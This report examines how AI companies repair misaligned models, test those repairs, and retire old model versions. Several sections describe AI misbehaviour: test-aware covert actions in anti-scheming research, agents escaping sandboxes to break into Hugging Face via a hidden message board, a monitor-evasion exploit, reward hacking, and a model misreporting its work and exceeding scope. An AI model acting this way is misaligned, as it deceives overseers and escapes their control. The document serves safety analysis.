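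Wang and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code, then repaired it with only 35 training steps on correct code, using four samples per step. (The paper gives the number of samples used in the repair as 120 in one place and 200 in another.) The rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original fault, worked nearly as well and left 0.5%. However, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with correct code.

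This was an unusually easy case, because the researchers had created the fault themselves with a short fine-tune and already had a test for it. They caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misbehaviour. Even in this case, some of the wider misbehaviours had not returned to their normal level after 180 steps.

Their other experiments suggest how a correction could go wrong. Misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health training examples were incorrect, or three-quarters of the code examples. Even training on harmless text written by people made GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they scored 0% on the main misalignment test, so a company that relied on that test would have missed the change.

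Looking inside the model may give earlier warning than the misalignment test. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active, but the test still detected no misalignment.

### Automated repairs of ten known faults

Chen and colleagues asked whether AI agents could find such repairs without human guidance. They chose ten faults, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed a method, trained the model, saw the scores and tried again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

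closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if one test showed no improvement.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The top scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best of about 150 noisy measurements. For comparison, 28 human safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods. On deception, their proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods closed 85%, but the researchers could not test and revise their ideas.

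The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on a much larger model, an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

The agent was optimising its score on the same automated audit that the researchers used for the comparison, and production training has to cover many behaviours that the audit does not measure. The result therefore does not mean that a company could replace its post-training with 2,400 examples. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. But if a company already has a good test for a fault, it may now be able to find a candidate repair in days. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight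 and Benton, 2026) introduced an earlier agent that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help.

### Why testing can take longer than training

Chen and colleagues checked the ten corrected models for side effects by testing their general knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The model corrected for reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without doing what the user wanted, also lost 10 points in mathematics. All ten repairs still passed because the tests were too small to distinguish drops of this size from chance.

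Suppose a model answers 70% of n test questions correctly. The margin of error is about

1.96 √(0.7 × 0.3 / n),

which is 6.4 percentage points for 200 questions. The researchers rejected a repair only if the margins before and after training did not overlap, so a drop of up to about 13 points could pass. Catching a drop of one point by the same rule would take about 32,000 questions, or 160 times as many. Better statistics would reduce that number, but a company has to check many abilities, and a one-point loss can matter to a product with millions of users.

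Changes to a model's training can also interact, as OpenAI suspects they did in the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Ten changes can combine in 1,024 ways, too many to test thoroughly, so engineers may discover a bad combination only in the finished model.

The list of tests also grows, because a new version can bring back an old fault. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new automated attacks. For agents that work for days at a time, a single trial may take days. Chen and colleagues expect such long trials to slow work on harder faults, because their own agents could try so many ideas only when each took about half an hour to train.

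If a version fails, engineers have to train and test another. Let T be the training time, V the testing time and s the chance that a version passes. If the attempts are independent, the average time to an acceptable version is

(T + V) / s.

In an invented example, if each attempt at a fix takes one day of training and 13 days of testing, and has a one-in-three chance of passing, the fix takes 42 days on average. Making the training instantaneous would save only three days, whereas doubling the chance of passing would save 21. A fix can therefore take weeks even when the fine-tuning is cheap.

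### What anti-scheming training left behind

Some faults are hard to test for because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran into this problem in work with OpenAI in September 2025. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues describe training OpenAI's o3 model to consult written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding relevant information. On 26 sets of tests that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

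That is a 97% reduction, but it still leaves one covert action in every 250 trials. The tests were designed to provoke this behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Further testing also revealed misbehaviour in a model that had earlier learned to pursue a hidden goal, even though the new training had largely stopped it from pursuing that goal.

The more serious doubt is that the 0.4% may understate how often the model acts covertly when it doesn't think it is being tested. The model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made it more aware of this and more common when they made it less aware. They could not rule out that this awareness explained part of the improvement. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 2% of the rest. Its measured rate would be 0.4%,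 but its rate in similar situations that it takes for real would be 2%.

More training against the same tests could make this worse by teaching the model to recognise them. In their work on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that made the model more aware of being tested. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on measuring that awareness, and a model might recognise a test without saying so.

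### OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to pass their test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, both published by OpenAI in 2026, are the main sources for the events up to late August.

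| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5–8 July | Security staff respond to an outage and rebuild the server; agents soon set up a new message board |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
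| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the break-in |
| 7 August | OpenAI decides that its coming Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its findings; its largest planned reinforcement learning run is still on hold |

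OpenAI already had effective quick fixes but had not applied them to these internal tests. It later found that adding ChatGPT's normal system prompt and software could cut the rate at which a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The company also had a monitor that reads models' written reasoning. OpenAI says the monitor's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

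Diagnosis was also slow, taking more than seven weeks from the first warning signs in late May to the alert of 19 July. The leaders who handled the server outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so they treated the outage as a narrower security problem.

OpenAI spent the two-week pause strengthening the isolation of its research systems, attacking them to find weaknesses and extending its monitoring, none of which required retraining a model. Many projects stayed paused for longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads involving Astra or cybersecurity still had to meet the new standard. On 7 August, OpenAI had also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were ready, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*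 (2026).

OpenAI has not given a cost for the delay. It estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. Unlike the cost of a retraining run, this cost continues as long as the models run.

OpenAI took until late August to find out why the models had misbehaved. Its staff reviewed the training records and found that one run had increasingly rewarded complex cheating. Impossible tasks seem to have made matters worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI proposes to fix this by rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their permissions.

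These remedies make sense given the diagnosis, but on 26 August OpenAI was still using smaller training runs to gather evidence that its models were aligned and its safeguards worked. The company was choosing to hold off on its largest run because it did not have enough evidence that the run would be safe, not because it lacked computing power.

Anthropic also could not identify a single root cause after it found that its models had breached real systems during tests, and it had seen no sign of anything so severe in its checks before release. The biased reasoning it found was less common in newer models, which Anthropic tentatively attributes to changes in training. If that is right, retraining reduced the fault before the company fully understood it. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution.

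### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This time, too, was spent on security engineering. OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI fixed before restarting training.

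The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the outside safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

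GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a case of failed retraining. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but announced on 28 September that it would not, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so gains in one version may not carry over to the next.

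OpenAI found GPT-6.1's faults before release, so it did not need a rollback. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, but had to wait longer for an improved model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and reporting its work to users, and described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off. OpenAI could presumably have added instructions or monitoring around the model, as it does with other products, so its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 suggests that these would not have been enough.

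On 17 November, 50 days after that announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. It could be a corrected GPT-6.1 or a separately trained model, so the 50 days measure how long customers waited for a replacement but are weak evidence of how long a correction took. OpenAI probably didn't shelve GPT-6.1 for lack of computing power, since it released a replacement so soon. The tests had already identified the misbehaviour, though perhaps not its cause. OpenAI probably had no fix it could train and test by October without losing too much of the model's usefulness.

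## How long AI companies keep old models available

When a company fixes a model by retraining it, the faulty version usually stays available. In December 2026 OpenAI still served GPT-4o snapshots from 2024, although it had released several generations of models since. Customers who have pinned an old snapshot can keep using its unfixed weights until the provider retires it.

### From release to retirement

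Providers often release a model as a preview before making it generally available, which means ready for use in live products. They later deprecate the model and then retire it, and some providers add a "legacy" stage before deprecation. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a legacy model as one that will get no more updates and may be deprecated later.

"Deprecated" means different things at different companies. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a deprecated model works as before until its last day. Microsoft, which sells models from OpenAI and other companies through its Foundry service, also closes a deprecated model to new customers, which limits how many more systems come to use it. When Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, it began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash instead.

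### Notice periods

The table gives the rules for generally available models as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google Cloud's *Model versions* stated them during 2026.

| Provider | Standard rule | Shorter periods | Stated exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice | 3 months for specialised variants and image models; as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance |
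| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice | None listed | None listed |
| Microsoft | Retirement 18 months after launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | 12 months for some other companies' models; 30 days' notice for previews | Security or compliance |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out; new access closes a month before retirement | None listed | None listed |

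Google's practice has varied widely. On its Gemini API, it gave 103 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 2.0 Flash in June 2026, when the model was almost 16 months old. It gave 15 days' notice for its Veo 3 video models. It replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after 56 days of general availability.

Anthropic used to give much more notice than its minimum before retiring a model. In the first half of 2025, it announced the retirement of Claude 2 with 181 days' notice and Claude Opus 3 with 189. Its five retirement announcements from December 2025 to September 2026 all gave 60 to 62 days.

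OpenAI is also retiring its models sooner. The June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 was scheduled to stay available for 40 months, until October 2026, and GPT-5 for 16 months. The smallest GPT-5.4 model is due to shut down in April 2027, after little more than a year. Earlier retirement limits how long a fault in a pinned snapshot can stay in use, but customers have to migrate more often.

Microsoft's customers know a model's retirement date from the start, but Microsoft names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best one available. Customers can test the replacement for about 90 days on the main global service, or about 30 days on reserved capacity. Even with 18 months' notice of the retirement, they therefore have at most a few months to compare the old model with its official replacement.

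### Why a correction usually means a new version

Microsoft says the weights of a generally available model version are fixed. It may patch the software that runs the model to close a security hole, but these patches do not affect the model's answers. Like Anthropic, Microsoft has to release a new version to correct the weights.

For a customer who never moves voluntarily, the wait for that correction is

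W = g + n,

where g is the time between the release of the corrected version and the announcement that the old one will retire, and n is the notice period. If a provider makes both announcements on the same day, g is zero, and the wait is 60 days at Anthropic's minimum or about six months at OpenAI's. But providers rarely have a reason to hurry. Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, typically a year after release. If a correction comes out two months after the faulty model and Anthropic keeps to that date, customers can stay on the faulty model for at least another ten months. Under Microsoft's 18-month rule, they could stay for 16.

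No provider appears to have rewritten the weights of an old dated snapshot. Microsoft reserves the right to change the weights of preview models, and it advises customers not to use them in live products. The image-encoding fault that OpenAI corrected in September 2026 seems to have been in the software around the weights. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API in May 2026. The change seems to have reached developers through the alias chat-latest, so it would not have affected anyone using a dated snapshot.

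Google came closest to an in-place correction when it redirected Gemini 3.7 Flash. Customers' software still sends requests for 3.7, but they now go to 3.8. All customers get any safety improvement in 3.8 on the same day, without doing any work, along with any new fault. Customers who had tested only 3.7 have no chance to decline the change.

Even a small change to a model that keeps the same name can go wrong. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning at two of its settings in ChatGPT, because users preferred faster answers. It also accidentally reduced the reasoning time at a third setting, meant for harder questions, and did not restore it until 4 February.

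### Emergency exceptions

As of August 2026, OpenAI promised "as much notice as reasonably possible" if it had to retire a model early because of safety or compliance concerns. Microsoft can order an emergency retirement if it finds a security or compliance problem in a model.

Neither company's published record shows that it retired a generally available model early under these clauses. When OpenAI explains past deprecations, it mostly cites declining use, better reliability and making it easier for developers to choose a model.

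On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would leave its API on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although the six-month minimum was already in force. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI may have used its exception to the minimum without saying so. But an urgent safety problem seems unlikely, since the company chose to keep all four models running for another three months. It may simply have wanted the computing capacity.

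Providers have acted much faster outside the normal retirement process. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a new snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. A year later, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a government order. Anthropic's 60-day notice rule lists no emergency exception, but it covers permanent retirement, and both models later returned. These cases suggest that a promise of notice would not stop a provider from suspending a model it considered dangerous. The promise matters more when a fault is serious enough to correct but does not justify cutting customers off.

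### When one GPT-4o snapshot retires

OpenAI's August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, has several retirement dates, depending on where it runs and whether a customer has fine-tuned it.

| Where the snapshot runs | Retirement date | Time since the date in its name |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, standard deployments | 31 March 2026 | Nearly 20 months |
| OpenAI's API, including fine-tuned versions | 14 January 2027 | 29 months |
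| Microsoft, fine-tuned versions | 1 October 2027 | Nearly 38 months |

Microsoft's standard deployments run in a single region chosen by the customer. When the snapshot retired on these deployments, Microsoft automatically upgraded them to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their deployment then stops working at retirement. GPT-5.1 was not available as a standard deployment until the upgrade, so customers could try it beforehand only on another type of service.

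Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's January date still stood on 26 November. OpenAI ends access to customers' fine-tuned versions on the same day as the original. Microsoft treats them separately and normally lets customers keep using a fine-tuned model after further training on it ends. In May 2026 it listed fine-tuned copies of this snapshot as available until October 2027. Copies that inherited a fault from the original weights could therefore remain in use at Microsoft for 18 months after the company retired its standard deployments of the snapshot.

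Suppose that GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, corrected a fault in this GPT-4o snapshot. OpenAI announced the snapshot's retirement 14 months later with three months' notice, so a customer who did nothing would keep the fault for about 17 months. The full six months' notice would have extended that to 20 months. If OpenAI had announced the retirement on the day it released GPT-5, with six months' notice, the customer would have kept the fault for six months. The delay before the announcement therefore affected the wait much more than the length of the notice did.

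OpenAI says that in some cases developers can keep using a model after its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for them. A model retired from one service may also remain available on another. For example, Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own API and to Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own dates for the Claude models they host.

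### The protest over GPT-4o in ChatGPT

OpenAI can withdraw a model from ChatGPT more easily than from the API because ChatGPT's users do not have to rewrite any software. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT as soon as it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying users objected, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some users had told him that nobody had ever supported them before.

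OpenAI could restore GPT-4o so quickly partly because it had never stopped running the model. Willison noted at the time that the removal affected only ChatGPT and that developers could still use the old models through the API. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users*.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Based on the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025, that would be 500,000 people. Business, enterprise and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks, according to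 OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had intended. Whether that was harmful is disputed. A critic named Terre, quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, argued that the model's training made it especially likely to flatter people, mirror their emotions and reinforce delusions. He saw people's resistance to its removal as evidence of this problem, because it showed how good the model had become at pleasing them. His argument is hard to test, since people also campaign to keep products that just suit them. Users told OpenAI they needed time to move creative work to another model, which is an ordinary reason to want an old version.

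OpenAI also found a way to reduce the risk without removing GPT-4o. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. If part of a conversation showed signs of acute distress, ChatGPT would pass that part to the updated model, even if the user had selected another model that does not reason at length before answering. This should have included GPT-4o, so the fix could reach people who had chosen to stay on the old model. It worked only inside ChatGPT, and developers who used GPT-4o through the API would have had to build something similar themselves.

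### Why companies retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A provider has to keep every model it offers ready on its servers, even those that few people use. Google gave a similar reason in September 2026, when it limited its Gemini 2.5 models, which it had not deprecated, to people already using them.

Anthropic concedes that retiring models has three downsides. People who value a particular model have to switch to another. Researchers lose access to models they are studying or comparing, which could include a faulty model and its repaired successor. Anthropic also says retirement creates risks to safety and to model welfare, since AI models might have interests that deserve protection. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes eventually to make past models publicly available again. If it does, it will have to decide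 what to do about faults in them that it has since corrected in newer models.

Because providers base these decisions on capacity, a model's retirement date is little guide to how dangerous it is. A snapshot with a known fault can stay available for a year if many customers pay for it, even as the provider retires a safer one that few people use. The fault may not affect the timetable unless the provider invokes its emergency exception.

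### A deadline the provider can enforce

AI companies deliberately keep models available during notice periods, even faulty ones. OpenAI says customers need the time to test a replacement and finish migrating. Without it, a customer might rush to a model that fails in ways the old one did not. If the old model's fault is minor, a rushed switch could easily do more harm than a few more months of using it.

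Retiring a model also forces customers to stop using it, including those who would otherwise never switch. American railways could keep running freight cars without air brakes for years, and the legal deadline for fitting them was postponed by 31 months. The provider of a hosted model can end use of an old version by no longer answering requests for it, without waiting for customers to install anything. Microsoft says it grants no extensions to its retirement dates.

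Model shutdown dates can still slip, though only by weeks or months in the two cases below. In August 2026 OpenAI recorded that it had shut down a March 2025 speech model, gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20, on 23 July. By November it listed the same snapshot for shutdown in January 2027. In *Deprecation notice*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reported that codex-mini-latest still worked four days after the shutdown date he had for it. OpenAI later listed a date almost four weeks after his.

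## Why customers stay on old model versions and when they move

Moving to a newer model can be as simple as changing the model's name in one line of code. Many customers still wait until the provider is about to retire the old version, or has already retired it. Some reasonably worry that the new model will break a working product. Others seem to have missed the retirement announcement.

### Prompts, output formats and testing

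Tursio sells a search tool that turns plain-English questions into database queries. It built the tool on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and refined its prompts until that model passed all its tests. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally than its predecessor. If a user asked for figures "over time", it might not sort them by date, because the old prompt didn't include that instruction.

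Each search in Tursio's product triggers an average of 33 calls to AI models, so if each call independently went wrong 0.1% of the time, about 3% of searches would contain an error. Tursio rewrote its prompts with explicit rules and examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The company had first moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but in April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would retire that model. A customer who moves early may therefore soon have to move again.

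A correct answer can also break a product, because software often has to read it before a person does. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes replied in a format that Tursio's software could not read, or added remarks such as "could not find". *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) measured a similar effect in the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. On an instruction-following test, the newer model scored 3.9 percentage points lower under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking ignored surface formatting.

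Their main finding was that an average score can hide losses on many individual questions. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the drop was unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, they shuffled the answers between versions 1,000 times, and the method found almost no false changes.

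| Move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |

These shares are probably higher than most customers would see, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests on which the models were inconsistent. They also kept the prompts the same, and Tursio's experience suggests that rewriting prompts can recover some of the losses. But a better average doesn't help a customer whose product depends on the questions that the newer version answers worse.

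Finding such losses takes repeated testing. If a model's success rate on some task falls from 90% to 70% between versions, a customer who tries the task once on each has only a 27% chance (0.9 × 0.3) of seeing a right answer followed by a wrong one. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, advise companies to treat prompts as specifications and retest them whenever the model changes.

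Customers pin a version partly so they can choose when to do this work. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) counts an unpinned model name as a bad coding habit because the model's behaviour can change without notice. It reports the habit in 36% of 200 open-source systems. Leaving the name unpinned is also the fastest way to get corrected snapshots, although a system that calls the alias for GPT-4o does not move to GPT-5.

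### Replacing Claude 3 Haiku at Verint

Verint, which sells software for customer service, faced a forced move when Claude 3 Haiku neared retirement. One of its products used the model to answer questions from documents, mainly for call-centre staff. The product handled an average of 5.3 million chats a month across six regions of the world. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how the company chose a replacement:

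1. It selected models that met its rules on bias, privacy, licensing and cost. Eleven remained.
2. It dropped models that could not reliably produce the XML format its software needed. This removed OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. Qwen3-32B had the same trouble, but examples in the prompt fixed it.
3. It compared how often each model answered correctly and how often it said it didn't know.
4. It dropped models that were slower than the old one or not clearly more accurate. Four more went.
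5. It checked the style of the answers, for example whether they used stock phrases such as "according to".
6. It chose a combination of models that covered every region and type of input.

Verint used another AI model to grade most of the answers, but first had to check the grader's reliability. Three people marked a sample of 146 answers by hand and had to agree on rules for difficult cases. On Verint's own test questions, the best automatic grader wrongly accepted 5 of 14 incorrect answers and rejected 3 of 40 correct ones.

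Errors like these make the difference between two models hard to read. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 38% of incorrect ones. If an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, one that the grader accepts is right with probability

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.38) = 70%.

An answer that the grader rejects still has a 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.62) = 14% chance of being right. A model whose graded score is ten points higher is therefore only about six points better. Casey and colleagues made a similar correction and also allowed for the small samples.

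The table compares Claude 3 Haiku with the five models that reached the last step. The accuracy figures are estimated gains on Verint's own questions, and the regions are the four outside the United States that the researchers list.

| Model | Gain in accuracy | Price | Regions available | Can process files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (old model) | n/a | Middle | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8 points | High | 1 of 4 | Yes |
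| Qwen3-32B | 9.8 points | Low | 4 of 4 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 points | Middle | 1 of 4 | No |
| Nova Pro | 5.6 points | High | 2 of 4 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 points | Middle | 1 of 4 | Yes |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the obvious successor, was the most accurate, but it cost more and was unavailable in three of the four regions. Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where customers needed to process files. A customer with similar constraints might have to keep using an old model because the new one isn't offered where its data has to stay.

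Verint had less trouble with prompts than Tursio did. Its old prompt worked surprisingly well on the new models, and neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. This may be because Tursio's software has to run the model's output as a database query, whereas people read Verint's answers and can cope with small changes in wording.

Customers who migrate may also miss a developer's fix if they switch to another company's models, as Verint did. If Anthropic had corrected a fault from Claude 3 Haiku in its newer models, Verint would have escaped the fault by leaving but would not have received the correction. Its users' safety now depends on how two other companies trained their models. Verint has over a dozen products built on language models and says this kind of migration happens about every 12 months.

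### Microsoft's three upgrade settings

Microsoft lets customers decide in advance when their standard deployments should move. Microsoft's *Working with models* gives the three settings:

| Setting | When the deployment moves | At retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade when there is a new default version | Within two weeks of the change | Already moved |
| Upgrade when the current version expires | On the retirement date | Moves automatically |
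| No automatic upgrade | When the customer moves it | Stops working |

Microsoft applies the second setting unless the customer chooses another. Suppose a corrected version becomes the default a year before the faulty one retires. A customer with the first setting would have it within two weeks, while one who had never looked at the settings would wait the full year. If Microsoft applied the first setting to customers who express no preference, fixes would reach them much sooner, but it would also change the behaviour of products whose owners had not tested the new version.

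Microsoft recommends the fast setting for early testing and suggests that customers with established applications may want to control upgrades themselves. It gives at least two weeks' notice before changing the default and keeps the previous major version until its retirement date, so a customer whose product breaks can switch back to it.

Customers who reserve capacity have to start each move themselves. Microsoft then transfers their traffic in 20 to 30 minutes without interrupting service, so almost all of their delay comes from deciding to move and preparing for it.

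### When developers replaced retired models

The largest study of actual migrations is Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026). Kim searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for commits (recorded code changes) that moved away from models or services that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had withdrawn. The search returned 22,555 commits from 2024 to 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those involved a model or service the provider had already shut down.

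Two graduate researchers independently checked 300 of the matched commits and judged only 62% to be genuine migrations. The others included updates to documentation or lists of models. False matches were more common among commits made before a shutdown, so the raw data overstated the share of migrations made in time. In the raw data, 72% of migrations came after the shutdown date. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates 82% (95% confidence interval: 79% to 84%).

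Kim describes these applications as having already started to fail, but the human checks support this for only some. The two researchers classed 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to a live product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of a breakdown, and 14% as tidying up. On these figures, roughly a third of all genuine migrations (0.82 × 0.40) were repairs to something that had stopped working. In other cases, the application may not have been in active use, or the developer may not have mentioned the problem.

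The code changes were usually small. The typical migration added six lines in applications that only send prompts to a model, but nearly 700 in applications built on fine-tuned models, because retiring a model also makes the customer's tuned version useless. In 94% of cases, developers had written the model's name directly into the source code. Only 4.5% of commit messages mentioned a set of tests for the new model, so careful validation like Verint's probably explains few of the delays. Several developers learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail.

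Popular projects were no better prepared than obscure ones, and experience did not seem to help much. In the 85 projects that faced more than one model retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and afterwards, although the later repairs came sooner. Some failures were hard to notice. For example, a feature for identifying animal breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because the program was written to give that reply when the model failed.

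Pinning a dated snapshot rarely caused a breakdown. The researchers who checked the commits named it as the cause in 6 of the 118 genuine migrations on which they agreed. They agreed less often on this question than on the others, so Kim treats the figure as a minimum. A low number makes sense because an alias usually fails too once the provider has retired every snapshot behind it. Pinning delays fixes mainly while the old snapshot still works.

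A late migration therefore matters for safety because the application remains exposed to faults in the old model's weights until the shutdown. If an application in active use still calls the model after it is retired, it had probably relied on that model for the whole notice period. After the shutdown, the application may be broken, but it is no longer exposed to those faults.

The study counts commits in public code, so a hobby project has the same weight as a product with a million users. It misses private code, abandoned projects and developers who changed models without naming the old one. GitHub's limit on search results also truncated the data for some of the busiest months. The 82% is good evidence that many developers act late, but it doesn't measure the share of AI traffic that stays on an old model until the end.

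### Whether longer notice helps

Late migrations made up 89% of the total for Anthropic, which gave 60 to 114 days' notice in these cases. The corrected figures for OpenAI and Google were 66% and 64%. The pattern is less regular for individual retirements, where the results are not corrected for false matches.

| Notice | What the provider retired | Late migrations |
|---|---|---|
| 60–76 days | Five Claude models | 79–97% |
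| 114 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% |
| 179–183 days | Four OpenAI models or model families | 59–97% |
| 234 days | GPT-4o realtime preview | 71% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% |
| At least 365 days, but the date moved | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% |

Kim fitted a regression to estimate how notice affects the odds of a late migration, meaning the number of late migrations for each timely one. It excludes Google, which doesn't publish its announcement dates. In the version corrected for false matches, the coefficient on the logarithm of the notice period is −1.36. Tripling the notice from 60 to 180 days therefore multiplies the odds by

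3^(−1.36) ≈ 0.22.

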